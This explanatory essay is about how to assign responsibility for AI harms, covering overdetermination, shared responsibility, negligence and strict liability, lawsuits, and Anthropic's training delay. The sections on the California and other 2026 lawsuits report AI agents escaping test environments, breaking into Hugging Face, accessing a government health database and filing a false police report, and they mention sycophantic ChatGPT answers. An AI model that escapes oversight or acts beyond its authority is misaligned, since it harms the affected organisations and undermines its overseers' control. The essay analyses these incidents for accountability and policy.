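Responsibility is also hard to assign when more people contribute to a harm than the harm requires. Suppose 100 firms can each deploy a certain kind of AI system, and a serious harm follows if at least 60 of them do. Eighty deploy it. If one of them had refused, the other 79 would still have caused the harm. Preventing it would have taken 21 refusals, which would have left only 59 firms deploying the system.

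To decide whether an act caused a harm, courts and philosophers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. If any one of the 80 firms had not acted, the harm would still have happened, so by this test none of them caused it, although together they plainly did. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Thompson discusses the same problem in the form of an excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is responsible. He therefore borrows a different test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

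In the example, any 60 of the 80 firms that deployed are enough to cause the harm, but 59 are not. Each of the 80 is therefore a necessary member of some group of 60 that is enough, so all 80 are causes, while the 20 firms that did not deploy are not.

This helps to assign blame afterwards, but a firm deciding what to do also wants to know whether refusing would achieve anything. Its choice settles the outcome only if exactly 59 of the other 99 firms deploy, which would make it the sixtieth. If each of the others deploys independently with probability *q*, the chance of this is

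C(99, 59) × *q*^59 × (1 − *q*)^40

where C(99, 59) is the number of ways to pick 59 firms out of 99. The result depends heavily on what the firm believes about the others:

| What the firm believes about the other 99 | Chance that its own choice is decisive |
|---|---|
| Each has a 60 per cent chance of deploying | About 8 per cent |
| Any number from 0 to 99 is equally likely to deploy | 1 per cent |
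| Each has an 80 per cent chance of deploying | About 1 in 576,000 |

Even a small chance that refusing to deploy will prevent a harm can be a strong reason to refuse, if the harm is large enough. Suppose the harm would cost the public $100 billion and deployment would bring the firm and its customers $50 million in benefits. If refusing has a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm, it prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, twenty times the benefits given up. If the chance is 1 in 576,000, it prevents an expected $174,000 or so, and on these figures the firm should deploy. But if the harm were the death of all eight billion people, refusing at the same odds would save nearly 14,000 lives in expectation.

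In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million.

The calculation fails if another firm would take the refuser's place, because the number of deployments then stays the same. It also assumes that firms decide independently, but real companies watch one another, which could make refusing more worthwhile. In the original example, a firm could not prevent the harm alone, but it would do so if it persuaded 20 of the other 79 to refuse with it.

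### Contributions too small to notice

A firm in that example either determines whether the harm occurs or has no effect on it. Other harms build up gradually, and Parfit invented a case to show why this is troubling. A thousand torturers each have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which turns up the current on every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. After all thousand presses, the victims are in agony, yet each torturer can truthfully say that no victim could feel the difference his press made.

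Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In 2011 Shelly Kagan tried to explain such cases without this principle. He argued that if the victims go from comfort to agony, at least one press of the button must make a noticeable difference, so every torturer risks being the one who makes it. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such press. If Kagan is right, the reasoning about the sixtieth firm also covers these cases, but if Nefsky is right, we need something like Parfit's principle to explain why the torturers act wrongly.

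Climate change is the usual real example of harm that no one chose. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, quoted in Vogel's *Responsibility in the Commons* (2015), describes millions of people making "tiny, almost imperceptible causal contributions" by driving cars and using electricity, without intending any harm. Jamieson thought this called for a new understanding of responsibility, but Vogel calls that claim misleading.

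Parfit's principle can show that a company is wrong to join in, but its practical weakness is that it doesn't establish how much the company should sacrifice when refusing will save no one. A company that goes bankrupt rather than replace its staff with AI may avoid doing wrong, but its former employees may still have to look for work at automated rivals.

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, the political theorist Iris Marion Young described Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy cannot find an affordable flat near her work, so she buys a car to commute. She then cannot pay the deposit on a flat, and she and her children may become homeless. The landlords and officials she meets all follow the rules, and some are kind to her.

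Young argued that looking for a culprit misses what has gone wrong. She held that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce such an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, which they can meet only by acting together. This responsibility concerns what they do next and does not imply guilt. People who have more power or benefit more are expected to do more.

This fits the gradual loss of human influence to AI quite well. A manager who automates an office to stay in business may not deserve blame, but could still support a rule that binds every competitor. But the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who fail in a duty to act eventually deserve blame for that failure. Her objection is convincing. It would be odd to say that a company that had spent ten years lobbying against such a rule deserved no blame and only had a duty to act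 in future.

### Whether there is always an upstream decision

Even when no one chose a harm, someone made an earlier decision that led to it, in the loose sense that people built the machines. But assigning responsibility on that basis would make the inventors of the transistor responsible for every harm done with a computer. A more useful version of the claim is that, for every such harm, someone earlier could have foreseen that kind of harm and prevented it.

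That version is often false, because the people who can see a danger may not be the ones who can stop it. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and change is expensive. Thompson finds that in organisations, too, those who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it. He adds that those with the power usually should have known.

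A harm can be traced back to someone's choice when the same people knew or could have foreseen the risk and had the power to prevent it. Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt after the public criticism of 2016. Eisenhower could have foreseen that a commander might misread the loss of communications, and refused to delegate launch authority. Neither the ministers nor Eisenhower needed to predict the particular victim or accident.

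By contrast, the trader behind the large sale in the 2010 flash crash could have sold differently but had little reason to expect a crash. The ChatGPT users who rewarded flattering answers neither foresaw the harm nor had the power to prevent it. Tracing the causes further back would reveal more people whose choices contributed to the harm but who had no real chance to decide whether it happened.

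Whether we can hold someone responsible also depends on how we describe the harm. Thompson notes that it may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage of an oil spill, but much easier to name someone who skipped a safety check. Likewise, perhaps nobody would choose for humanity to lose its influence, but a legislature might vote to let AI systems own property. Its members would be responsible for that law. Whether they were also responsible for what followed would depend on how much they could have foreseen and whether other countries would have passed similar laws anyway.

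### Negligence and strict liability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal inquiries into causation have two stages. The court first asks whether an act contributed to the harm, then applies rules that limit how far back responsibility extends. Without those rules, almost anyone whose actions contributed to an accident could be liable for it.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

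*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose monitoring software costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so leaving the software off would be negligent. If nobody could have foreseen that kind of accident, the victims would have to bear the loss themselves.

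Strict liability does not require fault. A company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the damage, however careful it was, and American courts apply a version of the rule to defective products. Victims must still show that the activity or the defect caused their injury.

The two rules also give companies different incentives. Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution, and each year it earns $2 million from an activity but still causes $3 million of harm. Under negligence it pays nothing and carries on, while under strict liability it loses $1 million a year and stops. Strict liability makes a company consider whether to do something at all, even when no accident is anyone's fault.

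Plaintiffs can sue for both negligence and strict product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does so against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with separate claims for defective design and failure to warn.

The law also has partial answers to overdetermination. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, courts have treated each as a cause. In 1980, California's highest court heard a case about women with cancer whose mothers had taken DES, a drug made by many companies. The women could not prove which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

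A similar rule might work for some harms from AI, but AI systems differ in how dangerous they are, whereas the DES manufacturers all sold the same drug. Liability also works only if the defendant is solvent and the courts still function after the harm. No company could pay for the collapse of a civilisation, so being liable for one would deter a company little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does.

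### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards during experiments, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

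California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. The case is not based on negligence, although the word "foreseeable" suggests it. The state therefore emphasizes the difference between what OpenAI said about its safeguards and what it did. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

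California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up profits from them and return money it improperly obtained. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

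OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said it had notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation.

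Both sides still have to prove their case. The reply that other companies have the same problem is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any claim that OpenAI could not have foreseen the danger. If every major laboratory knew that agents sometimes break out of tests, OpenAI should have planned for that kind of harm. The company could still argue that it took reasonable precautions by the standards of the time, or that nobody could have expected hundreds of agents to join in.

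Bonta rejects the idea of a responsibility gap, telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But California's lawsuit names only two corporate bodies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, along with placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The suit may establish that OpenAI is liable without settling who inside the company decided to run the tests unmonitored. Florida went further in June by suing Altman as well as the company.

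Another lawsuit from November 2026 avoids the objection that one company is being singled out. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other organisations, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The plaintiffs describe other incidents involving AI agents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A court order covering all five companies, unlike a penalty against one, would change what each could expect its rivals to do.

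### Creating decision points in advance

Courts usually act after the harm, but an organisation can require somebody to make a decision while there is still time to prevent it. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility. The organisation appoints people to watch for dangerous flaws in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they fail to do this, it is clear whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster.

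AI companies have tried several versions of this idea. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that set capability thresholds. A threshold might be the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic also appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its policy, and in October 2024 gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders.

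In terms of the five questions, a threshold creates a moment for a decision and, if tests come early enough, time to make it. Naming an officer establishes who decides, and a risk assessment gives that person some knowledge of the stakes. Whether the officer has real authority depends on what happens when the chief executive disagrees.

Thompson argues that overseers need both independence and knowledge, but warns that these conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Before the Gulf oil spill, one federal agency, which the government later split up, promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety. An AI company repeats that mistake if it asks the executive in charge of a product launch to judge whether the launch is safe.

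In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes putting some of these safeguards into law. He argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Under his proposals, companies would assess the risks every time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

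Embedded evaluators would know far more than an outside inspector, but Thompson's warning applies to them too, since they would work alongside the people they were judging. Government power to block a model gives someone outside the company the final decision. Eli Lifland (2026) supports that power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is still weak, but he thinks government power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

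Risk thresholds for individual releases work badly when harm accumulates across companies. Suppose a regulator blocks any release that would add more than a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and 80 companies each release a system that adds an independent 0.5 per cent. Every release passes, yet the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995^80, or about 33 per cent. To prevent this, someone would have to limit the total risk and divide it among the companies, as governments do with some kinds of pollution.

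### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had yet reached, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

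As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This guards against a rapid cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei proposes a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Lifland's group estimated how much these measures would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

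| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For the six-week training delay, they estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though they noted that this figure is probably slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because only one training run is delayed and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They also measure only lost time, whereas Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training began. If Anthropic does that, the delay could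 be worth more than the two or three days suggest. Lifland also thinks the waiting period is useful as practice.

Anthropic's decision came at a clear moment, and whoever made it had authority, some knowledge of the danger and plenty of time. But refusing may not prevent the harm, because a company can delay only its own work. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its nearest rival in 14. If the leader waits six weeks, the first such system arrives six weeks later. If it waits a year, the first system arrives only two months later, because the rival builds it. Unless rivals also slow down, the leader can delay the system by no more than its lead.

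Amodei expects some competitors to follow. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He is an executive defending his own strategy, but his account has some outside support. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Adding evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, however, so this example is weak evidence that competitors would copy a long delay.

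A law could bind every American company, but the same problem would then arise between countries. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei also favours coordination with China on safety, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would end the pause and have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing the race.
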